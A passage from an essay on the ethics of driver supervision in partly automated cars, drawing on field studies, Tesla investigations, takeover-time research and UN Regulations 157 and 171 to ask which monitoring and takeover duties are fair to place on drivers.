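The best-known evidence that drivers can supervise automated driving comes from *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), by Lex Fridman and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They recorded drivers in 21 Teslas over about 323,000 miles, roughly a third of them with Autopilot on. They examined nearly 19,000 occasions on which Autopilot was switched off or overridden, many of them in tricky situations, and concluded that drivers had generally stayed alert enough to take over when needed.

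This is evidence against the view that nobody can supervise a car. But these drivers met a tricky situation every ten miles or so, which gave them plenty of practice and regularly reminded them that the car could fail. They were also a small group of early owners, who may have been unusually interested in the technology. The study could not show how they would have coped with a system that went wrong once a year. The lack of serious crashes doesn't prove much either, because the Autopilot driving came to only about 180,000 kilometres. At the German rate of one injury accident per 1.46 million kilometres, ordinary drivers would probably have had none over that distance.

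More recent field studies are less encouraging. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues' *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (2025) followed three groups, 29 people in all, who drove Volvos for four weeks. By the second half of the trial, the drivers were more likely to handle a phone or other distraction, or take both hands off the wheel, when using Volvo's Pilot Assist than when driving manually. Two of the groups got worse over time. The third was highly distracted from the start, perhaps because its members drove a lot on roads where the system works well. According to The Star's *Drivers more likely to be distracted while using partial automation tech* (2024), the volunteers were distracted for 30 per cent of the time they used the system.

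In a companion study, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the American research organisation that ran both studies, followed 14 people using Tesla's Autopilot for more than 12,000 miles. The cars gave 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles, and drivers usually responded within about three seconds by nudging the wheel. The IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* explains that many of them quickly learned the timing of the warnings. The IIHS took this to show that cars train drivers to nudge the wheel by accepting a nudge as proof of attention.

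These studies are small, and part of the difference may be because drivers switch the automation on mostly on easy roads, where they might look away more anyway. The studies also measure what drivers choose to do, not what they are able to do. The change over time matters more to the ethics of the duty than the amount of distraction does. Because looking away almost never causes harm, drivers seem to learn from experience that it is safe.

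Some drivers had poor information to begin with. In an IIHS survey described in CBT News' *Many drivers using partially automated vehicles treat them as fully self driving*, about 40 per cent of Autopilot and Super Cruise users said the system had at some point locked them out for inattention. The institute's president, David Harkey, said early adopters still had a poor understanding of the technology's limits.

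It is unclear whether this distraction causes more crashes. In Motor1's *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work*, Jessica Jermakian, who leads the institute's vehicle research, said that its data showed no safety benefit from adaptive cruise control and lane centring. In WTOP's *New driver-assist, self-driving tech promising, but complete safety data still years out* (2026), Harkey said that such systems can improve safety, but worried about distraction. The two statements are compatible if the systems prevent some crashes and inattentive drivers cause others. Neither statement means that Level 2 cars are crashing in large numbers, and the data do not support that claim.

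### How many errors a driver would have to catch

The number of crashes depends on how often the car makes an error that needs rescue and how often the driver misses it. Drivers also cause some crashes by intervening when the car was doing fine. So:

*crash rate = (errors needing rescue per kilometre × share the driver misses) + crashes per kilometre caused by mistaken interventions*

Germany has one injury accident per 1.46 million kilometres. A car that makes one error every 10,000 kilometres would make 146 errors over that distance. If every missed error causes an injury, and we leave mistaken interventions aside for now, the driver can miss only one of the 146 for the supervised car to do no worse than the German rate. That means catching about 99.3 per cent of them. The table also includes better cars, and gives the time between errors for somebody who travels 15,000 kilometres a year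 with the automation always on.

| Errors needing rescue | Share the driver has to catch | Time between errors for one driver |
|---|---|---|
| One per 10,000 km | 99.3% | 8 months |
| One per 100,000 km | 93% | Nearly 7 years |
| One per 1,000,000 km | 32% | 67 years |

These error rates are only illustrative, and no maker publishes a figure that would fit the first column. But the table shows why better software could make the driver's job harder, even though it leaves her fewer errors to catch. The software in the second row makes a tenth as many errors as the software in the first, so its driver could miss ten times the proportion of them and the same number would go uncaught. But she also gets a tenth of the practice. If the lack of practice makes her ten times as likely to miss an error, the better software has saved nobody.

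This has a limit, because drivers cannot miss more than all of the errors. If they miss 28 per cent, as in the Volvo experiment, the car would meet the target once it made no more than one error every 409,000 kilometres or so. If they miss every error, the car would need to make no more than one per 1.46 million kilometres, at which point it would match the old German rate without a supervisor. The worrying range is between these two rates, where the car is reliable enough to make drivers less attentive but they still have to catch some of its errors.

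Mistaken interventions raise the share of errors that drivers must catch. If drivers caused one crash every 3 million kilometres by taking over wrongly, that share would rise from 93 to about 96.5 per cent in the second row. Nobody has a good estimate of how often such crashes happen. In July 2026, federal investigators confirmed that a driver had overridden Tesla's Full Self-Driving in a fatal crash (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*). That finding alone does not establish that the software would have avoided the crash.

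### Cameras that watch the driver

Early Level 2 cars checked for attention by measuring force on the steering wheel, which reveals little about where the driver is looking. Most makers now use a camera aimed at the driver's face. Software estimates the direction of the eyes and head, starts a timer when they turn away from the road, and warns the driver when the time runs out. Tesla once required owners to move the wheel from time to time but now relies on an interior camera, according to TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026). This makes the 2024 finding about nudging somewhat dated.

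The Ford system in the San Antonio crash timed how long the driver looked away from the road and would give its first warning after five continuous seconds. In the last five seconds before impact, the driver looked at the screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and back at the road after each, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. Each glance at the road reset the timer, so the system classified him as attentive although he had watched the road for only one of those five seconds. NTSB investigators calculated that he had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

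In Philadelphia, the camera recorded the driver as looking towards the windscreen, but she was holding a rectangular object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put another person in the same position in a similar car, and the system consistently classified looking at a phone there as looking at the road.

Engineers can fix both of these faults. The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), which gives new cars safety ratings, asks for a warning when the driver looks away for three seconds at a time, or for ten seconds in total within any thirty. Only a two-second look at the road resets the count. Euro NCAP also tests whether the system can detect a phone held high on the wheel. A system built to this standard would probably have warned the San Antonio driver about his pattern of glances, though he had already received two warnings in the last half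 minute and looked back at the screen after both.

UN Regulation 171, which took effect in 2024, makes driver monitoring a condition of approval for Level 2 systems in the European Union, Japan and other places that apply UN vehicle rules. The system must check whether the driver is physically and visually engaged. If the driver looks away for five seconds, the car must warn the driver to look back at the road, and it must escalate its warnings if the driver doesn't. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car must stop itself. The regulation also requires makers to guard against overreliance and forbids them to mislead customers about what the system can do. The United States has no comparable federal standard, and the NTSB has recommended that NHTSA require monitoring that detects repeated short glances away from the road and phones in the driver's line of sight.

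At 120 kilometres per hour, a car travels about 167 metres in five seconds, so even a driver who obeys every warning can miss a lot. A larger problem is that a camera can detect that a driver is looking at a stationary car, but not whether she expects her own car to brake for it. The reminders in the Volvo experiment did all that could be expected of a monitoring system, and more than a quarter of the drivers still crashed.

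Driver monitoring is therefore a good remedy for misuse but only partly addresses other problems. It makes the duty to watch the road fairer, because it can alert a driver whose attention has drifted, and it gives courts better evidence of whether a driver was looking at the road or ignored repeated warnings.

### The investigations of Tesla's supervised system

Two NHTSA investigations into Full Self-Driving, the Level 2 system that Tesla now labels "Supervised", bear directly on what its drivers can do. The agency opened one, on traffic violations, in October 2025. *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (NHTSA, 2025) reports 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 injuries and no deaths, in a fleet of about 2.9 million vehicles. Most of the incidents involved cars driving through red lights or moving into oncoming lanes. *Tesla granted more time in US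 investigation into its self-driving tech* (Ott, 2026) reports that the count had reached 62 by December.

Unlike the Fords, which failed to act, the cars in these cases made a wrong manoeuvre, and even a fully alert driver may have no time to respond. Some cars stopped correctly at a red light and then drove into the junction. Others changed into an oncoming lane with little notice. NHTSA is asking whether such unexpected manoeuvres "forestall the driver's supervision", and whether drivers had enough warning or time to respond. That is close to asking whether drivers could have met their duty to supervise. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action. A local who had seen the error before could have kept a foot over the brake, but a visitor would have had no reason to.

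The other investigation concerns fog, glare, dust and other conditions that impair the cameras. NHTSA opened it in October 2024 and upgraded it in March 2026 to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can precede a recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system did not detect the poor conditions, or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla concluded that an update to the detection system might have affected three of the nine. The investigation now covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026).

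NHTSA was still requesting documents in July. Its letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), says that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired the system, or that they had to avoid the hazard themselves. Tesla has repeatedly argued that it tells drivers to be ready to intervene at all times. Both could be true, because a general instruction to stay ready does not tell a driver that the cameras have just lost the car in front.

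Neither investigation measures how well Tesla's drivers supervise. Complaints and crash reports cover errors that drivers missed or found frightening, but nobody counts the errors that drivers corrected and didn't report. Tesla also told NHTSA about limits in its data that may have left some crashes unreported. The formula above cannot be filled in without the number of errors and the number of rescues.

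Crashes have continued. In October 2026, a Tesla drove through a closed stretch of motorway in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two police officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said that he was asleep with Full Self-Driving on, though investigators had not confirmed that it was active. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, reported on three more deadly crashes in partly redacted federal records. If the Fairfield driver's account is true, he is easy to blame, but it also raises the question of why a car with a camera pointed at him kept going.

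### Keep drivers engaged, or relieve them altogether

Banks, Shaw and Large (2018), in *Keeping the driver in the loop*, reviewed the research on partly automated cars and concluded that the driver must stay "in the loop" at all times. They complain that the ethical debate has focused on how driverless cars should choose between victims and neglected what makers already expect of drivers. In their view, designers have a moral responsibility to consider how a system affects the person supervising it, and automating a task without doing so amounts to what Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley called "abuse" of automation. Banks and colleagues also object to crash investigations that find each part of the car in order and then blame human error by elimination.

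Banks and colleagues use the fatal Tesla crash of May 2016 as their example. NHTSA identified human error as the main cause, and data from the car showed that the driver had his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of a 37-minute journey. They do not deny that he was inattentive, but they think an explanation should also cover what would lead a driver to trust the car so much, including the name "Autopilot" and the long periods in which it worked.

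Letting drivers share the steering can help keep them engaged. Some systems switch off when the driver turns the wheel, while others accept small corrections and carry on. *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (IIHS, 2024) reports that drivers used to systems that switch off were less willing to steer or put their hands on the wheel in difficult situations. This result is more about what drivers say they would do, or are inclined to do, than about crashes avoided. Still, it fits Greenlee and colleagues' finding that people stay attentive longer when they are driving. The drawbacks of shared steering are that the car keeps to the middle of its lane less precisely and the driver gets less rest, which is much of what buyers pay for.

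The opposing view is that makers should stop relying on the driver. Google adopted this view after testing a motorway system on its own employees in the early 2010s. Cameras in the cars filmed people napping, putting on make-up and using their phones at speed. The company, whose car project later became Waymo, abandoned the system and worked on cars that need no driver. Banks and colleagues accept that automation will bring its full benefits only when the driver is completely removed from the task, but they want drivers kept engaged because cars in 2018 could not yet do without them.

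The disagreement is mostly about what to do until cars can drive unsupervised, and the answer depends on where the car falls in the table. It would be reckless to let the driver stop watching a car that errs every 10,000 kilometres. Keeping her on watch for an error that comes once in 67 years is close to pointless, and prosecuting her for missing it would be cruel. For the cars in between, a maker can reasonably ask the driver to keep her eyes on the road, leave her phone alone and respond to warnings, since ordinary people can do this and a camera can help them. But it cannot reasonably count on her to catch nearly every error that comes without a warning. If the car's safety depends on that, the maker should restrict it to roads and speeds where it makes fewer errors, or give more of the driving back to her.

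## Taking over when the car asks or fails

A Level 3 system frees the driver from having to watch the road for long periods, a task people do badly. But when the car sends a takeover request, she has to go from reading to driving within seconds, perhaps at motorway speed and after an hour without looking out of the windscreen.

### The steps of a takeover

Suppose she is reading on a tablet when a tone sounds and a symbol lights up on the dashboard. She has to notice the alert and look up at the road, which most people do within about a second. She puts the tablet down and moves her hands and feet to the controls. She also needs situation awareness, which means knowing what is around the car, what it means and what is likely to happen next. If a crashed car is blocking her lane, she must choose between braking and changing lanes, and she should check that nobody is beside her before changing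 lanes. After she acts, she has to steady the car.

These steps overlap, and her hands can be on the wheel well before she understands the scene. Researchers usually measure *takeover time* from the request to the driver's first deliberate input. *Take over!* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013) counted an input as deliberate if it turned the steering wheel by two degrees or pressed the brake pedal by 10 per cent, and many later studies use the same thresholds. So a takeover time of three seconds means only that the driver had begun to steer or brake by then, and she may need several more seconds to get safely past the crashed car.

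How hard it is to take over depends mostly on how much warning the driver gets. In a planned handover, the car detects well ahead, usually from its map, that the stretch of road where it can drive itself will end. A request with a short time budget comes when the sensors detect a problem a few seconds away, such as the crashed car.

A car that fails suddenly gives its driver little or no warning. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles* (2025) describes tests of two real cars that drifted out of their lanes in some situations. One car warned the driver an average of 0.56 seconds before leaving the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds. A driver who already had her hands on the wheel and her eyes on the road might correct the drift, but she would have to notice it herself, because the warning comes too late to help.

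### How long drivers take

The fullest evidence on takeover times comes from *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), which pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Its 520 average takeover times, one for each group and condition, had a mean of 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

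Drivers took over in 3.95 seconds on average when nothing was urgent and 2.25 seconds when a collision was close. In experiments that directly compared long and short time budgets, drivers took 1.35 seconds longer with the long one. People use spare time to check the mirrors or adjust their seat, so takeover time reflects motivation as well as ability. An unhurried driver who takes ten seconds may be able to take over sooner, and a driver who brakes after two seconds in an emergency may have braked before she understood what was happening.

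In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) measured how long 26 people took to resume control of a simulated self-driving car on a motorway, without time pressure. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and their times were longer and more variable when they were reading a newspaper than when they were monitoring the system. The requests came every 30 to 45 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), so someone who has had no request for an hour may well be slower.

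Eriksson warned designers against using a lead time of about seven seconds, drawn from emergency experiments, for routine handovers. Routine handovers, such as those before a motorway exit, do not require drivers to rush, and drivers who feel rushed may swerve or brake harshly when there is no danger.

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found that takeovers go better when drivers have more time than they need, but get worse when the time budget is unnecessarily long. Drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues suggest that the car should use cues such as posture and gaze to predict how long the driver will need in the particular situation, then add a buffer. They calculated an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds and an average buffer of 6 seconds from the time budgets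 recommended in earlier experiments.

That total of nearly nine seconds is a rough guide at best. Liang and colleagues' table includes nine experiments that compared several time budgets. In six of them, the recommended budget was the longest one tested, so a longer one might have worked better.

Almost all of this evidence comes from simulators. Only five of Zhang and colleagues' 129 studies used a real car, and people may hurry less when a crash cannot hurt them. Liang and colleagues cite a road study of 1,143 takeovers in cars from four manufacturers. The takeovers took 1.14 seconds on average, but the people in those cars were test drivers whose job was to watch the road, so the figure is weak evidence of how quickly a car owner who is reading would take over.

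### Quick reactions and good driving

An experiment by Gold and colleagues shows why a quick response can be a bad sign. In a simulator, 32 BMW employees rode at 120 kilometres per hour while doing a distracting visual task on a screen. The researchers told them the system was flawless and needed no monitoring. After about 14 minutes, the car ahead swerved and revealed an accident blocking the lane, and a tone signalled the driver to take over. Half the drivers had five seconds before they would hit the crashed vehicles, and half had seven. A separate group met the same accident while driving manually.

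The drivers given five seconds to take over braked after 2.06 seconds on average, about a second sooner than those given seven. But they checked their mirrors and blind spot less, and three of them stopped needlessly or swerved onto the hard shoulder. Only a minority in either group looked over their shoulder before changing lanes. Some of them could have hit another car if the next lane had not been empty.

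Even with seven seconds to take over, these drivers performed worse than people who had been driving all along. Their manoeuvres were more violent, with peak accelerations averaging 5.7 metres per second squared, about three times the manual drivers' 1.8. With five seconds, the figures were 6.8 and 2.9. The difference between the two automated groups was not statistically significant, so the experiment is stronger evidence that seven seconds is too short than that seven is much better than five. The groups were small, but the participants were mostly young and worked for a carmaker, so a cross-section of drivers would probably have done no better.

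Marios Sekadakis and George Yannis found a similar pattern in a more recent review of 51 studies, according to a summary by NRSO, a Greek road safety observatory. Shorter takeover times were associated with harsher acceleration, more wandering within the lane and moderately more crashes. The quick takeovers may not have caused the crashes, because emergencies make people react quickly and also make crashes more likely. Still, a regulator who judged systems by drivers' average reaction time could approve the system that frightens drivers most.

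### Why the slowest drivers matter most

An average takeover time also hides the drivers most likely to crash. Most people respond within a few seconds, but a small number take much longer. In *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues repeat others' warning that designing for the average driver excludes a large part of the driving population.

Suppose that takeover times average 3.3 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.4 seconds, which is typical of experiments in moderate traffic, and follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. The driver also needs time to complete the manoeuvre after her first input. In one study that Liang and colleagues describe, drivers needed at least four seconds for this to keep collisions below the researchers' limit.

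| Time budget | Drivers who have not acted when it runs out | Drivers who do not have 4 seconds left when they act |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 11% | Nearly all |
| 7 seconds | 2% | About half |
| 10 seconds | 0.2% | 5% |
| 15 seconds | Under 0.01% | 0.1% |

With a time budget of seven seconds, the average driver acts in less than half that time. Yet if a fleet of cars makes 100,000 such requests, about 2,000 drivers will not have acted by the time the car reaches the obstacle. The table overestimates how many drivers fail to act in time when the budget is short, because drivers hurry when they have to. For long budgets it probably underestimates the number, because a smooth curve doesn't account for drivers who have fallen asleep. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about their own averages, noting that crashes may come from very rare delays and that studies often left out participants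 who never reacted.

### Age, phones and drowsiness

Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age, even though some of the experiments compared people of about 20 with people of about 70. Older people have slower reflexes, but they may compensate by taking over promptly when they don't strictly have to, or by getting less absorbed in what they are reading. Results vary between experiments. Liang and colleagues cite one in which older readers took 4.33 seconds and younger ones 3.61, and another in which there was no significant difference. There is little evidence about people over 80.

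Other differences between people may matter more. *Highly automated driving* (2025) tested which mental abilities predicted whether a driver would avoid a collision during a takeover. Working memory, the ability to hold and use information for a few seconds, was the strongest predictor, followed by hand-eye coordination and driving experience. This makes the duty hard to assign fairly. The answer to Hart's second question, whether this particular person could have taken the precaution, may depend on an ability that no driving test measures and that drivers cannot judge for themselves.

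Holding a phone or tablet is a clearer problem. It added 1.33 seconds to the average takeover in the experiments that Zhang and colleagues compared, whereas a visual task that left the hands free added only 0.29. Gold and colleagues found no significant difference between a handheld screen and a fixed one, but with so few drivers they could easily have missed one. Zhang and colleagues conclude that drivers should not use handheld devices if a request could be urgent. That seems reasonable to ask, because a driver can easily watch the film on the car's own screen, which the car can switch off when she needs to take over.

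Researchers know least about drowsiness, which may be the greatest danger. In a few experiments, people with their eyes closed needed 1.19 seconds longer to take over than alert people with nothing else to do. But closing one's eyes in a laboratory is very different from being asleep at the end of a night shift, and few studies recorded how drowsy their participants were.

Practice helps drivers take over faster. They were about one second faster the second time than the first, nearly as large a difference as putting down the phone makes. It would be easy to have every buyer practice a few takeovers before using the system on the road, but nobody knows how long the benefit lasts if the car then asks for help only once a year.

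### What UN Regulation 157 requires

UN Regulation 157 sets rules for Level 3 systems on motorways, which it calls automated lane keeping systems. It entered into force in January 2021, and the United Nations (2020) treaty record lists 57 parties. It first limited these systems to 60 kilometres per hour. The main amendments, which GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* dates to January 2023, raised the limit to 130 kilometres per hour and added rules for lane changes and minimal risk manoeuvres, in which a car reaches a safer state on its own.

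The regulation allows the system to work only while the driver is in the seat, belted and available, and the car has to check this. When the car needs her to take over, it issues a takeover request and keeps driving. If she does not respond, it must make the warning more insistent within four seconds, and it must shut off whatever she was watching on its built-in screens. If she has not taken over, the car starts a minimal risk manoeuvre, but no sooner than ten seconds after the request unless there is a severe failure. It turns on the hazard lights and slows down, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared, until it stops or she takes control.

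At 130 kilometres per hour, a car that keeps its speed travels about 360 metres during the ten seconds. It then needs another 160 metres and nine seconds to stop. For a planned handover, the regulation requires the car to ask early enough that it can still stop before the permitted stretch ends. At that speed, it must ask at least half a kilometre before the end.

A car can rarely detect a stationary vehicle half a kilometre away, so this sequence would be too slow for the accident in Gold and colleagues' experiment. The regulation therefore requires the car to be able to stop by itself behind a stationary vehicle blocking its lane, from any speed at which the system operates. If a crash is imminent, the car must brake or steer without waiting for the driver.

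A takeover request demands less of the driver if the car can stop safely on its own. If the automation switches off when the time to respond runs out, a driver who responds too late may kill somebody, and the person most at fault may be whoever told her she could read while the car drove. If the car can stop safely, a slow driver usually causes only a delay. The state can still rightly blame her for ignoring a request, but it has no reason to say that she let somebody die. An eighty-year-old who needs fifteen seconds to take over can also use the system, because the car will stop safely if she is late.

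Stopping is safer than the alternative, but a car stopped in the fast lane at night still endangers everyone behind it. Drivers should still respond when they can, and someone who regularly lets the car stop so they can finish a film takes other people's safety too lightly. The 2023 rules on lane changes matter because a car that can move to the hard shoulder before stopping would depend less on the driver. A later section covers who is liable during the ten seconds.

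### A gap in the definition of Level 3

The engineers Toshiyuki Inagaki and Thomas Sheridan argued in 2019 that SAE's definition of Level 3 left out the most important part of the design, which is what the car does if the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over. In the 2016 edition they criticised, the car disengages an appropriate time after the request, even if that leaves nobody driving.

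They compared several ways of designing the request. Let *p* be the probability that the driver takes over in time, *a* the benefit if she does, *b* the benefit if the car reaches a safe state by itself, and *c* the cost of having nobody in control. The expected value of each design is then:

*car switches off when the time runs out: p × a − (1 − p) × c*

*car keeps driving until the driver takes over, and otherwise stops: p × a + (1 − p) × b*

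The second design is better by (1 − *p*) × (*b* + *c*), which is positive unless every driver always responds. Inagaki and Sheridan also considered a third design, in which the car stops safely if the driver refuses the request but switches off if she does nothing. It ranked between the other two. The option to refuse, which the 2016 definition did not include, helps a driver who looks up, sees a confusing scene and knows that she cannot cope with it.

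They concluded that SAE should either change Level 3 or add a level between 3 and 4. SAE's 2014 edition had described such a system, which warned the driver several seconds ahead but could reach a safe state if she didn't respond. Regulation 157 in effect requires the design they ranked highest.

The proof is short because its assumptions nearly contain its conclusion. Almost everyone would agree that a car that stops safely is better than a car with nobody in control, but it is less certain that the car can always stop safely. If the fault that triggered the request has also disabled the brakes or sensors, *b* may be close to zero or even negative. The argument therefore also supports fitting cars with backup brakes, steering and sensors.

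One might also object that a car that can always reach a safe state is already a Level 4 car, whatever its maker calls it. Inagaki and Sheridan reply that the user of a Level 4 car is not expected to respond, whereas the user of their car is. This dispute is largely about labels, and it matters less to the driver than whether anyone gets hurt if she does nothing.

Another of their results concerns a car that slows down as it issues the request. Slowing down gives the driver more time and may keep her from panicking, so more drivers take over. If the car would otherwise have stopped by itself, this is an improvement only when *a* is greater than *b*, that is, when the driver would handle the situation better than the car. If she would handle it worse, persuading her to take over increases the danger.

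### When the driver takes over by mistake

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin had the same worry about drivers who grab the wheel when the car is driving well. The drivers who stopped needlessly in Gold and colleagues' experiment had at least received a takeover request, but other drivers override the automation without one.

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 drove through a T-junction at the end of a residential street in Katy, Texas, and into a house, killing a woman inside. Full Self-Driving, a Level 2 system, was on. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), says that the driver had overridden the system by fully pressing the accelerator, and that the car was travelling at more than 70 miles per hour where the limit was 30. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the driver was not drunk and that, according to a Tesla executive, the pedal was still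 down after the crash.

Nobody has yet established why the driver pressed the accelerator. He told police he had passed out, but his phone contained searches for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough", according to The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*. He may have wanted the car to go faster, meant to brake and hit the wrong pedal, or lost consciousness with his foot on the pedal, in which case he did not intervene in any morally relevant sense. The car's data would look much the same in all three cases, but he would clearly deserve blame for flooring the accelerator only in the first.

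Some news reports went further than the investigators. Fortune (2026) carried an account saying the finding suggested the software was not to blame, and The Next Web wrote that the NTSB had found that the driver was the cause. The NTSB says it is still determining the probable cause. It is fair to infer that the software did not initiate the acceleration to 70 miles per hour, but the driver's override does not settle whether the car should have allowed it.

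A Level 2 driver has to be able to override the system, since she is there to correct it. She also uses the accelerator to make a hesitating car pull out at a junction, the sort of help Nyholm and Smids had in mind. But hardly anyone needs full power in a street that ends at a house 100 metres ahead. A car that detects that the road is about to end could limit how far the pedal overrides it, just as Regulation 157 already requires Level 3 systems to disregard a light, accidental touch on the steering wheel. A car designed to block mistaken inputs could sometimes block correct ones too, so makers should limit only inputs that are almost never right.

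### Which takeovers drivers can manage

Nearly any licensed driver who is awake can perform a planned handover. Even the slowest person in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment took less than half a minute, so a minute's notice would leave plenty of time to put things away and study the traffic. In return for that notice, it is fair to require the driver to stay sober, awake and in the seat, and to respond promptly. The car should monitor the driver for signs of sleep.

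A request with about ten seconds' notice is also reasonable if the car can stop safely when the driver doesn't respond. Most drivers will take over in time, especially if they have practised and aren't holding a phone. Without a safe stop, ten seconds is not enough, because the maker would be relying on even the slowest driver in several hundred to take over in time. Seven seconds is too short for a driver the maker has invited to read, even though most people will react in some way by then.

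It is unfair to make drivers responsible for catching sudden failures if they are allowed to look away. An attentive driver with her hands on the wheel will catch some failures, which is a good reason to keep her there while the car still needs her. But once the manufacturer tells her she can read while the car drives, it has to build a car that can stay in control after a fault for long enough to call her back or stop.

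## Smaller tasks: approving, informing and preparing

A driver who takes over has to do all the driving at short notice. The car could instead keep driving and ask her for one thing it lacks, such as permission or a piece of information.

Suppose a Level 3 car is driving itself through a city when a double-parked delivery van blocks its lane. The car stops behind the van. It can pass only by crossing the solid center line, which its software will not do without permission. A chime makes the driver look up from her book, and the screen shows "Lane blocked. Cross the line to pass?" There are several ways she could help the car get past the van, including some she could have used before she left home.

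| Task | What she has to see or know | Time she has | If she does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve passing the van | Whether the oncoming lane is clear, and will stay clear for long enough | As long as she likes, but each gap in traffic lasts only seconds | The car waits |
| Tell the car what the van is doing | Whether its driver is unloading or about to move off | Until the van leaves | The car waits |
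| Wave an oncoming driver through | Whether that driver has seen her, and what her own car will do next | A few seconds | The other driver decides alone |
| Choose another route | Whether a detour is worth it | Until the last turning before the van | The car keeps to its route |
| Check the car and the conditions before leaving | Whether the cameras are clean, the weather is suitable and she is fit to drive | Minutes | The car may set off with a fault |

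A slow answer does little harm in most of these tasks. If an eighty-year-old takes half a minute to decide about the van, she delays the people behind her by that long. A wrong answer can still kill somebody, so the most important question is whether ordinary drivers answer correctly.

### Why ask a person at all

David Mindell, the historian whose idea Nyholm and Smids took up, argued in a 2015 book that engineers should often aim for a good combination of human and machine. Software can hold a steady distance from the kerb all day. A person who sees a man carrying parcels away from a parked van knows at once that it will be there for a few minutes. Engineers could spend years trying to build that knowledge into the software, even though someone in the car already has it.

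In *How to navigate the intermediate levels of vehicle automation?*, van Nes, Christoph and van Schagen (2025) make a similar case. They complain that technology is pushing people into a role they are bad at, waiting in reserve for the automation to fail. They want designers to start from what people do well.

Mindell's argument has weakened somewhat since 2015. Robotaxis now drive through busy cities with nobody in the driving seat, so a person there is clearly not essential. But their operators still have staff who help from outside the car, as a later section explains, so human judgment has mostly moved rather than disappeared. For a privately owned car whose driver is already in the seat, Mindell's reasoning still seems sound, provided the car asks her about things she can judge.

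The van is a promising case for this. The car has already stopped, so the driver doesn't have to react quickly. The question is specific, so she doesn't have to search the whole scene for problems. The question also partly concerns what another person intends to do, which people are used to working out.

### Choosing what the car does next

Walch, Sieber and colleagues, in *Towards Cooperative Driving* (2016), tested a request much like this one. In a simulator, 32 people watched film trailers while the car drove itself along a country road at 80 kilometres per hour. Two hundred metres before a broken-down car, a message warned of an unidentified obstacle, and the car began slowing to 40 kilometres per hour. Four seconds later it offered them a choice between accepting a right turn before the obstacle and taking over. In some trials they could also have the car pass the obstacle on the left.

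The car carried out the manoeuvre they picked. In the researchers' general design, a driver who rejects or ignores the proposals gets a takeover request, and the car stops if she ignores that too.

When the proposals were lawful, participants accepted one of them in 238 of 256 trials, and 26 of the 32 participants said they preferred choosing a proposal to driving. They took between 10 and 11 seconds on average to answer, far longer than the two or three seconds of a typical takeover, partly because some waited for the spoken message to finish. Touching the screen was about a second faster than speaking.

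Those times would be a problem if the car could not stop by itself. The warning and the answer together took about 15 of the 18 seconds available before the car reached the obstacle, which left roughly three seconds for anyone who then decided to drive. A moving car should therefore ask its driver such a question only if it can stop safely without an answer. The car behind the van meets this condition because it is stationary.

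### Approving what the driver cannot see

The van may block the driver's view of the oncoming lane. If the car needs about 30 metres to pull out, pass the van and return to its lane, this takes a little over six seconds when it accelerates gently from a standstill, at 1.5 metres per second squared. Pressing the button and starting to move might take another two seconds. In those eight seconds, an oncoming car at 50 kilometres per hour travels about 115 metres. The driver therefore has to see about 145 metres of empty road ahead before she approves. If the van hides all but the nearest 40 metres, she cannot tell whether passing is safe.

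*Cooperative Overtaking* (Walch, Woide and colleagues, 2019) showed how badly this can go. Another 32 drivers sat in a simulated automated car that came up behind a slower car on a two-lane road. The slower car blocked the sensors, so the automated car asked the driver whether to overtake. Before each request, the drivers did a memory task on a screen. In the first twelve trials, there was no oncoming traffic at the time of the request, and drivers typically approved within two and a half seconds.

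In the final trial, without warning, a car approached at 100 kilometres per hour from about 246 metres away. The two cars would meet in about five seconds, so the driver only had to wait briefly for it to pass. Only 8 of the 32 drivers waited. Four others approved too early but cancelled in time. The automated car had to overrule the other 20 and return to its lane. Seven of them approved too early again after being overruled.

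Habit probably explains much of this, since the drivers had learned from twelve clear roads in a row that "yes" was the right answer. Some may also have relied on the car to refuse a dangerous manoeuvre. One driver admitted that people click the button too thoughtlessly, and another had tried approving and then cancelling to see the oncoming lane. The researchers had deliberately made the car follow at only 18 metres, which restricted the view and provoked mistakes. The failure rate is therefore not an estimate of the rate on real roads, but a carmaker could easily recreate the same conditions by accident.

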